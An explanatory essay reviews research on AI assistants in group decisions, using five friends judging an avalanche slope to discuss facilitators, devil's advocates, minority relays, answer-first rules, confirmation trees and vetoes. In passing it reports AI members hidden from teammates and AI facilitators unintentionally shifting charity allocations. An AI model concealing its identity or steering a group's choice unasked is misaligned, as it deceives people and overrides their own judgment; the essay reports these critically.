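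The break-even figures shouldn't be used to predict results on other tasks, because the 13 and 15 points come from crowdworkers with only small bonuses at stake. People might defer less if a mistake could kill them, just as Marcoccia's participants asked for less advice when they could lose money. They might defer more to an AI with a better record than COMPAS, which would change both numbers. If a group resists bad advice better than individuals do, as in the logic-puzzle experiment, its members can gain from deciding together even when the AI is often wrong.

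## How an AI should take part in a group's discussion

So far, the assistant on Jonas's phone has only rated the slope. It could instead ask whether anyone has noticed cracks in the snow today. The assistant needs no information about the slope to ask this, and Ruth could answer in one sentence without contradicting anybody. Researchers have begun testing AI systems that join discussions this way, with mixed results.

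### Five roles for an assistant

An AI can take several roles in a discussion, and one system may combine them:

| Role | What the AI receives | What it says, and when | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a verdict | Data about the decision | A recommendation, often before the discussion starts | The group adopts a wrong answer |
| Arguing against the emerging view | The discussion, and which way the group or another AI leans | Objections, at the start or whenever somebody supports that view | People ignore it, or it talks them out of a good decision |
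| Supporting a minority | The discussion, sometimes with private messages from the dissenter | The dissenter's case, once a majority has formed | The others dismiss the case, and the dissenter feels worse |
| Asking for missing facts | The discussion, but not necessarily the facts | Questions, before the group settles | People share the facts but don't use them |
| Managing turns | Who has spoken, and how much | Summaries and invitations to quiet members | People feel included, but the same members dominate |

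Giving a verdict is the only role that requires the AI to be right about the decision itself. Jonas's assistant has a regional bulletin and a map of slope angles but can't see the snow, so it is badly placed to give a verdict, but it can still ask who has seen what. The other roles require it to follow the conversation. Most of the experiments with these roles used typed chat, which gives an AI a complete record of who said what. Five people talking in the wind would have to leave a microphone on for the AI to follow them.

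### Why groups miss facts that their members know

Psychologists study this problem with *hidden profiles*, tasks in which the best option shows only if members pool facts that each holds alone. Suppose the friends are choosing between the slope and a route through the forest. All five know that the slope has fresh snow, sunshine and a short approach, and that the forest is sheltered. Each also knows one thing against the slope that the others don't. Ruth saw the crack, Karin remembers which way the wind blew, and Jonas read about a weak layer. The other two noticed a recent avalanche nearby and a sharp rise in temperature. Count each fact as one point for or against a route:

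| | Slope | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that all five know | +3 | +1 |
| The one fact that each person holds alone | −1 | 0 |
| Total as each person sees it | +2 | +1 |
| Total with every fact pooled | −2 | +1 |

All five prefer the slope and would vote for it, although their combined knowledge favours the forest. A crack should count for far more than sunshine, but equal points keep the example simple.

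The forest looks better than the slope only if the friends mention at least three of their five private facts. If each friend has a 20 percent chance of mentioning theirs, that happens on 6 percent of mornings. At 50 percent it happens on half of them, and at 80 percent it happens on 94 percent. Whether an assistant can change the decision by drawing out one more fact therefore depends on how many the group has already heard.

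Groups tend to leave such facts out. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) explains that people mention what everybody knows more often than what they alone know, and that they favour facts that support the option they already like. People also rely more on information that others confirm, according to *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025). Nobody else saw the crack, so the group is likely to rely less on Ruth's report of it.

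### Facilitators that ask for facts

Alsobay and colleagues asked 281 groups of five to choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. The task was a hidden profile, meaning that each person's own facts favoured the runner-up, but all the facts together favoured another city, by 6 points to 2. Some groups had no help, and some saw a message encouraging them to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either an untrained person or the AI model GPT-4o. Neither facilitator received any facts about the cities. The AI wrote to the group every 90 seconds and often called on people by name.

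| | No help | Message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more facts than groups without help, but they didn't choose better. The differences in the last row could be due to chance, though the margin of error rules out an improvement over no help of more than about six percentage points. Even without help, most groups mentioned enough facts to identify the best city, but only about half as many chose it. Getting Ruth to mention the crack may not be enough if the others are already set on the slope.

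Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in a newer experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. For each candidate, each member saw four facts that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had one that wrote to the whole group, and a third had an AI that messaged each member privately.

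After each new chat message, the facilitator used one AI model to score, from 0 to 100, how useful each of three interventions would be: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate by presenting an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. If the best option scored above 70, a second model wrote the message. If somebody typed something new in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again. The facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't identify the best candidate.

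All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6 percent) and in 26 of 46 (56.5 percent) with either kind of facilitator. The improvement is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The odds of a correct consensus were 2.7 times as high with a facilitator, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 6.28.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why one facilitator helped and the other didn't. Córdova and colleagues told the hiring groups that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so anyone who had heard the facts could count the ratings. People choosing a city had to judge how much each fact mattered. Members of a hiring group also started with facts that pointed to different candidates, whereas everyone choosing a city began with the same wrong favourite. The hiring groups could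 earn a bonus of $1.50 each for a correct consensus, while the city groups got a flat fee. The newer facilitator also used a more capable model, GPT-5, and did more than ask for facts.

Part of the gain may also come from how the researchers counted success. A hiring group succeeded only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous. Without one, some of these groups might have split two to one in favour of the best candidate. An AI that makes groups more unanimous helps when they are right, but it could also lead the last dissenter to accept a wrong choice.

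The friends' decision is closer to the city task. They all start out liking the slope, and nobody has given them a rule for weighing a crack against good snow.

### An AI with facts of its own

Zercher and colleagues gave a hidden-profile task to 81 teams, with 215 people. Some teams had only human members, while others included an AI member based on ChatGPT. In some of the AI teams, the AI had all the relevant information. In the rest, it had only part of the information, as the people did.

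Teams with an AI decided more accurately than human teams when the AI had centralised knowledge, but not when it had partial knowledge. An AI with partial knowledge moderately reduced the usual problems of sharing information, but its teams tended to mistrust it and make poor use of what it told them.

An AI that has all the facts needs a good discussion much less, since it can supply the missing ones itself. On a mountain, though, the assistant will nearly always have only some of the facts. It may have the slope angle to the nearest degree but no record of the crack. The experiment suggests that merely adding such an assistant to the party as another member may not help, so it matters how the assistant uses the facts it has.

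### Steering a group without meaning to

A facilitator that never gives a verdict can still influence the outcome. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three discuss how to divide money among charities. The 879 participants helped to allocate a real $7,200, and groups that agreed more had more say over where it went. In the larger of two studies, 225 groups each held three five-minute discussions: one with no facilitator, one with an AI that mainly summarised, and one with an AI that stepped in when it detected problems such as agreement without reasons.

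Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, perhaps because there was little room for improvement. In the first round, half the groups scored above 91 out of 100 for consensus after their discussion. But the facilitators changed where some of the money went. The share people gave to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting AI than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one.

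With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 such comparisons, and one would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent test by luck. Both of these shifts passed a much stricter 0.1 percent test, so they are unlikely to be due to luck. The transcripts suggest that the shifts happened because the facilitators repeated the splits people had proposed, which made unusual proposals look more like serious options. There was no correct way to divide the money, so the shifts weren't necessarily mistakes, but nobody had asked the AI to cause them.

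Something similar could happen at the foot of the slope if Jonas says "let's go right to the top" and the assistant's summary begins with "Jonas proposes the summit", because the group then hears the boldest plan twice. It may be safer for the assistant to summarise what people have observed than what they want to do, though leaving out an observation can still mislead the group.

Participants mostly preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the three members contributed about as unequally as before and wrote slightly fewer messages. In the smaller study, which compared AI models, GPT-5 mini wrote nearly six times as many words as the three people combined. Parisi and colleagues warn against judging a facilitator by how much people like it.

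### Arguing against the AI or the majority

Some groups appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever they are about to decide. An AI can take this role so that no member has to risk a friendship by arguing. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with 120 groups that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each person made a prediction, saw another from an AI model called RiskComp, and then discussed the case with the group.

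Every group outside the control condition also had a devil's advocate running on GPT-3.5. It argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the view most members had started with. One version posted three short criticisms at the beginning and then posted nothing more. An interactive version replied whenever someone gave a reason for the view it opposed.

Only the interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp significantly improved accuracy. The evidence for that is thin, because the p-value was 0.047, and if none of the four advocates had any effect, there would still be about a 19 percent chance that at least one would appear significant at the 5 percent level. No advocate significantly reduced the groups' reliance on wrong predictions. The improvement also came mainly from the kinds of cases RiskComp had been trained on. The advocate didn't reliably help with Black defendants with few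 earlier offences, where groups most needed to doubt RiskComp. The researchers had deliberately left such defendants out of its training data, and it was right about only 37.5 percent of those in the experiment.

An advocate that always objects would do so whether the prediction was right or wrong, so its objection alone is no evidence either way. It can help only by making people think harder or by raising a good point. Groups with the interactive advocate against RiskComp talked for longer but didn't enjoy it. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. Like the charity study, this experiment suggests that people's ratings are a poor guide to how well a group is deciding.

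People can also learn to ignore staged objections. When the advocate repeated itself, one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, argue that AI makes a poor challenger inside a discussion because it has no beliefs or social stakes. They would prefer that people use it beforehand to sharpen their own arguments and rehearse replies. They haven't tested this, but it fits the friends' situation, because the others know the assistant won't be under the slope if it slides.

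People may take an AI's dissent more seriously if they don't know it comes from an AI. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), some teams included AI members without the human members knowing. The AI members generally made little difference to individual performance, but on an analytical task, people in teams with one contrarian AI improved more than people in all-human teams. Five friends reading an AI's advice on a phone already know its source, and deceiving them about who is speaking would be a bad way to keep them safe.

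A devil's advocate can also push a group toward danger. If four of the friends want to go home, an AI that automatically opposes the majority will argue for skiing the slope. Since wrongly skiing it is much worse than wrongly going home, an assistant should challenge a decision to accept danger more readily than a decision to avoid it.

### Speaking for someone who is outnumbered

An AI could also help somebody like Ruth by making her case for her. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a system for groups in which some members have more power than others. A person who disagrees can send the AI a private message, which it rewords and posts as its own opinion. It posts after about eight messages from the group. If nobody has written to it privately, it makes up a counterargument, so the others can't tell whether a real person disagrees.

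Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, then tested this system on 24 groups in South Korea. Each had three "seniors" and one "junior", who were discussing a promotion or the choice of a contractor. The researchers gave the junior reasons to prefer a bolder option and told the seniors that they would decide whether the junior got a bonus. Every group held one discussion without AI. In the other, half the groups had an AI that only made its own counterarguments, and half had one that also secretly relayed the junior's views. Afterwards, the juniors rated their experience on a scale from 1 to 7:

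| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relayed their views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI's own counterarguments made juniors more satisfied, and one said they helped by showing that somebody else disagreed too. But when the AI relayed juniors' views anonymously, which was meant to protect them, the juniors felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors didn't know whose views they were hearing, and the juniors watched them brush those views aside. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Juniors also had to work out what to tell the AI while following the discussion, then wait for its turn to speak. The falls in safety and satisfaction were statistically significant, but only 12 juniors used the relay, so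 the exact figures are uncertain.

Neither system gave juniors much influence over the result. Across all the discussions, about 80 percent of final decisions matched the seniors' preferences. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the groups would have decided better by listening to the junior.

A relay would suit Ruth even less, because her observation matters more than her opinion. "I saw a crack shoot through the snow ahead of my skis" is strong evidence. If the AI instead asked, "Have you considered that the snow may be unstable?" without mentioning a witness, the group would lose most of that evidence, because an assistant might ask the same question on any winter morning.

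### One shared assistant or one for each person

The five friends could share one assistant or each consult their own. In a study by Córdova and colleagues, 26 of 46 groups were correct whether messages went to members privately or to the whole group. With so few groups, though, either method could be as much as 20 percentage points better than the other. The two methods seemed to work somewhat differently. Groups that got messages together shared more private facts about the best candidate than groups without a facilitator (2.3 compared with 1.7). Groups whose members got private messages didn't share significantly more, but they spent about half as much of their discussion repeating facts that everyone already had.

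People preferred the shared facilitator on seven of eight survey questions, most clearly on whether they felt they were collaborating with it. Some who got private messages disliked that the AI "had different responses for every group member". Secrecy may be more of a problem on a mountain, where the friends have to trust one another with their lives. If Karin discovers that the assistant has been privately encouraging Ruth to object, she may doubt them both. But Córdova and colleagues cite earlier research in which private nudges worked better than public ones. Quietly asking Ruth whether she has anything to add would help her a little without speaking for her or hiding anything about the snow.

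Sharing an assistant also lets people see how the others use it. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students solve programming problems alone with an AI, in pairs with an AI each, and in pairs sharing one. Students used less AI-written code when they had a partner, and least when the pair shared an AI. The students said they used the AI more responsibly because they knew their partner could see what they were doing. Now, Jonas reads the advice and tells the others that the route is "fine". If all five could see the screen, he might read the advice more carefully, and the others could notice a warning he had skipped.

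Personal assistants have another problem when they make arrangements with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. Both the settings and the users were simulated. In one setting, the agents ordered group meals or made group bookings, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent met that request about twice as often as the teams did.

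The teams often failed because of bad timing. In nearly every completed run, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but the agent had the request in view before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of those runs. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 73 percent succeeded when they blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46 percent when they changed nothing. Giving one agent sole charge of the order helped no more than rerunning the attempt unchanged.

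Separate agents don't have to do worse than a single agent. In a simulated clinic, agents representing individual patients booked 70.5 percent of urgent cases in time without stranding another patient, while a single agent booked 84.3 percent. After the researchers told the separate agents to insist on same-day appointments and to act on information from relatives, those agents booked 95.3 percent. These simulations can't show how people would behave, but they suggest that when assistants plan a trip together, none of them should confirm the route while a message about a crack is unread.

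Five assistants wouldn't amount to five opinions, either, if they all ran on the same model and read the same bulletin.

### What the assistant could ask at the foot of the slope

None of these experiments put anyone in physical danger. The urgent patients in the clinic were simulated. Participants in the charity study handled the most real money, but they were giving it away and couldn't lose any of their own. In the other studies, people had at most a small bonus at stake. Any advice on how an assistant should behave on a mountain is therefore inferred from much safer tasks.

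The evidence favours a shared assistant that asks about facts before it discusses plans. It could ask all five friends whether they have seen cracks, recent avalanches or wind-blown snow that day. Ruth can answer that more easily than "does anyone disagree?", because she can report the crack without opposing Karin. The assistant should then repeat what she saw and name her as the source, so that the others can question her. Groups often hear a fact without using it, so the assistant should also say how the crack affects its own rating of the slope. If it rated the slope acceptable without knowing about the crack, it should withdraw the rating.

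Asking also carries a risk, because the group can mistake silence for evidence that the slope is safe. Suppose the slope is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, a dangerous slope shows somebody in the party a warning sign half the time, and that person mentions it 80 percent of the time when asked. Safe slopes show no such signs. Nobody would report a sign on 60 percent of dangerous slopes, so silence lowers the chance of danger only from 50 to 38 percent. The question is still useful, but an assistant that responded to silence with "no hazards reported, good to go" would be giving the group another bad verdict.

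## Decision rules that keep members' judgments independent

An assistant that asks good questions can still do harm if the friends hear its rating first, because some may never form their own view. They can prevent this by agreeing beforehand on who speaks when, how to count opinions and how many objections it takes to stop. Researchers have tested parts of such a procedure, but apparently they haven't tested all of it together or tested any of it on a group in danger.

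### Answering before the advice appears

Each friend should first judge the slope privately. Researchers call rules like this *cognitive forcing functions*, because they make people think before they can accept a ready-made answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). For example, a doctor may have to consider a second explanation before settling on a diagnosis.

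*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such rules with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Sometimes its suggestion appeared at once, but under the three rules people saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

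| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing rules reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so accuracy must have fallen by about five percentage points on the meals where the AI was right. The three rules didn't differ significantly, so answering first wasn't clearly better than waiting. Overreliance fell significantly only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

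Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with the image, and eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing it. On findings where radiologists usually agree, those who saw the AI's assessment immediately were correct slightly more often when the AI was right (96 versus 94 percent) and less often when it was wrong (62 versus 66 percent). Early advice had little effect on findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists checked them more carefully. The friends might also take more care when their lives are at stake.

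### From private scores to a discussion

Once the friends have each formed a private view, they have to share their views without simply converging. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate figures such as the number of murders in Switzerland in a year. Students gave five estimates for each question. Seeing other people's estimates between rounds made their answers more similar and made them more confident, but didn't make the groups significantly more accurate.

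Those students saw only numbers, but the Delphi method can also let people exchange reasons. They estimate privately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, used a version of this method to forecast 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and starfish density. Seventy-six people in eight groups gave private estimates. After a discussion, 58 of them gave second private estimates, which the researchers averaged within each group. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall, and so did six of the eight groups. Some of the largest gains came from clearing up what a question meant. No comparison group answered twice without a discussion, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from talking.

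Keeping members' judgments independent isn't always best. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Groups did better with unequal influence among members when a few first estimates were extremely high. They did better with equal influence when estimates clustered evenly. If the friends score the risk from 1 to 5, no score can be extremely high, so equal influence probably suits them, although the reanalysis didn't cover such scales.

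The assistant could reveal its rating before or after this discussion. In Natali's puzzle experiment, groups that settled on an answer before seeing the advice gave up fewer right answers but rejected more good advice. A reasonable compromise, though this exact order is untested, is to reveal the rating after everyone has given a private score and described what they saw, but before they agree on a plan.

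### Reasons that the friends can check

Giving more reasons doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The assistant should therefore give reasons that the friends can check on the spot, such as a slope angle of 34 degrees, which they can measure, rather than a claim that the slope is "82 percent safe", which they can't check.

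In *To Trust or to Think*, telling people how confident the AI was when it was unsure made no significant difference. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe experiments in which people did make good use of an AI's stated confidence, but those people had many chances to use its advice. Skiers seldom find out whether a rating was right, so they can't learn how far to trust a stated percentage. Telling them what the assistant can't observe is probably more useful, though this inference is untested.

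### Combining judgments without showing the advice

A group can also use an AI's judgment without showing it to members before they decide. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a rule called the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI each judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

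If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the tree gives the right answer with probability ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a. With h = 0.7 and a = 0.8, that is 83 percent, slightly better than the AI's 80 percent.

Berger and colleagues tested the rule by recombining more than 41,000 existing judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The rule beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

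The decision tree, which uses a tiebreaker when the first person and the AI disagree, did better because people who see advice after forming a view usually keep that view. When the AI was right and contradicted them, they adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time, while the tiebreaker agreed with the AI 71 percent of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people who saw the advice. People and AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

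This makes the tree a poor rule for accepting danger. It was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Suppose those figures applied to advice to ski, and wrongly skiing were 20 times as bad as wrongly staying off. The tree would be the better choice only if at least about 96 percent of the AI's recommendations to ski were right. Letting any disagreement stop the group would be safer than asking a third party to settle it, but Berger and colleagues didn't test that change.

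### Counting votes and scores

Majority voting makes a group more accurate than its members only if each member is more likely to be right than wrong. In *Safety in numbers*, Ebert and Morreau (2022) describe how even competent skiers can be more likely to be wrong when a weak layer is far more reactive than their tests suggested. If misleading evidence leaves each of five skiers with a 20 percent chance of being right, their majority vote is right only 6 percent of the time.

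Majority voting can also fail to rank the routes when there are more than two. Suppose Jonas ranks them slope, forest, ridge; Karin ranks them forest, ridge, slope; and Ruth ranks them ridge, slope, forest. Two of the three prefer the slope to the forest, two prefer the forest to the ridge, and two prefer the ridge to the slope, so each route loses to another. Ebert and Morreau suggest that each member score every route for risk and that the group compare the routes' median scores, which always gives a consistent order.

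A middle score can hide a lone warning, though. If four friends score the slope 2, 2, 2 and 3 and Ruth scores it 5, the middle score is 2, the same as if she had seen no danger. Scores are useful for ranking the routes that nobody has ruled out, but the group shouldn't use them to decide whether a route is acceptable.

### What a veto is worth

Avalanche instructors often teach that any member of a party can veto a slope. Suppose a slope is dangerous, and each of the five friends independently has a 30 percent chance of noticing the danger and always objects if they notice it. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent, so at least one objects 83 percent of the time.

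If the whole group defers to the assistant without looking in 60 percent of cases, the veto can work only in the other 40 percent. The group then catches 0.4 × 0.83, or about 33 percent, of the dangers. The rate is this low partly because everyone defers on the same occasions. If each friend failed to look 60 percent of the time independently of the others, each would notice 12 percent of dangers and the group would catch 47 percent (1 − 0.88⁵).

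The cost of a veto is that somebody will often object to a safe slope. Suppose all five look, and each wrongly sees danger on 10 percent of safe slopes:

| Objections needed to stop | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous slopes avoided | 83% | 47% | 16% |
| Safe slopes given up | 41% | 8% | 1% |

Compared with requiring two objections, a single veto avoids 36 more of every 100 dangerous slopes but gives up 33 more of every 100 safe ones. If one slope in ten is dangerous, the single veto is better when skiing a dangerous slope is more than about eight times as bad as missing a safe run. If a dangerous slope slides under only one party in 50, an avalanche must be more than about 410 times as bad as a missed run for the veto to be better. If only one slope in 100 is dangerous, that figure rises to about 4,500, but most people would still rather miss that many runs than be buried.

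The group could still lose patience with giving up four good slopes in ten. If teasing made people so reluctant to object that each noticed and reported a danger only 10 percent of the time, the veto would catch 41 percent of dangers instead of 83. The friends can make a veto easier to accept by having another route ready, so that they lose only a slope and not the whole day. The 83 percent also assumes that people miss dangers independently, but all five may miss a weak layer buried under smooth snow.

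These figures are invented, and the case for a veto rests on reasoning and practice. Bright (2010) noted in *Group Dynamics and Decision Making* that there was little evidence on how backcountry groups communicate and decide. Ebert and Morreau argue on similar grounds that a group of four may have enough reason to stop if two members judge a slope unsafe.

The assistant could have a limited veto too. Suppose it flags 80 percent of dangerous slopes, and its misses are unrelated to the friends'. Counting its warning as a sixth objection would raise the share of dangerous slopes caught from 83 to 97 percent. If it also flagged 20 percent of safe slopes, the share of safe slopes given up would rise from 41 to 53 percent. To give up fewer safe slopes, the group could override a warning if all five friends agreed and could name a relevant fact that the assistant lacked. The assistant's approval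 should never cancel a friend's objection.

### Who runs the procedure and what reopens the decision

One person should make sure that everyone answers, but shouldn't be able to order the group to ski. This rule is a reasoned guess, since appointing a safety lead helped teams of AI agents, but trying to make pilots feel more accountable had no clear effect. All five share responsibility for the decision to ski, because any of them could have stopped it.

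The friends should also agree on what would make them reconsider a decision. Sierra Avalanche Center's *stop talk* guidance recommends gathering face to face, away from distractions, to review the expected conditions, safety margins and turnaround times, then planning the route as far as the next stopping point. Between stops, any new sign of danger should reopen a decision to ski, but the friends should reconsider a decision to stay off a slope only if they have new evidence about the snow. Otherwise, the keenest friend can keep asking until the others give in. The case for treating the two decisions differently is also based only on reasoning.

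### The five friends try it

In the car park, the friends agree that anyone can rule out a slope, and that the forest is their alternative. They ask one of the two quieter members to run the procedure, since Jonas has the phone and the others tend to defer to Karin. At the foot of the slope, Jonas tells the assistant to hold back its rating. All five can see the screen, which reads:

"I've rated this slope using this morning's bulletin and a map of slope angles. I can't see the snow in front of you or tell where the wind has put it. I would advise staying off if you see cracks, collapsing snow, a recent avalanche or fresh wind-blown snow. Before I show you the rating, I'd like each of you to choose a risk score from 1 to 5 without talking. Then I'd like each of you to tell the group one thing you've noticed about the snow today and whether you would ski this slope. Any one of you can say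 no without having to convince the others."

The members hold up their fingers at the same time, so nobody can copy Karin. Four of them show two or three fingers, and Ruth shows five. The facilitator asks Ruth to speak first. She describes the crack, and Karin speaks last.

Jonas enters what Ruth saw, and the assistant replies: "I rated this slope 'acceptable' without knowing about the crack Ruth saw. Cracking is a sign of unstable snow, so I'm withdrawing that rating. I advise you to stay off the slope and out from under it. Has anyone seen anything that affects the forest route?"

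Karin may think the crack was harmless, and she can explain why. But under the rules the friends agreed on, her opinion isn't new evidence, so the slope stays closed. They then score the forest route the same way before they set off.

### Objections to the procedure

People in a hurry may skip the procedure just when they need it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists moved further towards AI advice under time pressure. But answering first needn't take long. Fogliato's radiologists didn't take detectably longer when they had to record a diagnosis first, although their times varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. Holding up fingers takes a few seconds. A veto can't settle the choice for a party that can't safely stay where it is, perhaps because a storm is coming and every way home is exposed. That party would have to rank its routes by risk and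 take the safest.

The evidence is mixed on whether someone with training should have more power than a novice. Hemming and colleagues found that neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own expertise predicted accuracy, but they studied forecasts of reef conditions, which differ from judgments about snow. Expertise did matter in the confirmation tree, where people of average ability gained 9.7 points over ordinary AI advice when a strong performer broke their ties and lost 3.3 points when a weak one did. The friends could reasonably give Karin's view more weight when they choose between two acceptable routes. Her training is a weaker reason to overrule Ruth, who saw something that Karin didn't.

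People can come to do any check without thinking. *Who Does What?* reports that some studies found cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who grow tired of constant alerts. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes successes and failures, including a study in which training in forcing strategies didn't reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. Skitka's training, by contrast, did reduce errors of commission. Friends may be less likely to answer mechanically if each has to name something they have seen instead of ticking a box, but nobody has tested this on skiers, and after 20 uneventful trips they might still answer without looking.

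Finally, people who commit themselves first may refuse good advice afterwards. The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's view, including about 5 percent of those where it disagreed with them, although the AI was more accurate. They were also less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. For the friends, such stubbornness is most dangerous when they have all decided to ski and the assistant warns them not to. The limited veto helps because the warning stops them even if nobody changes their mind. But five people who badly want to ski may still agree on some fact that the assistant didn't know.
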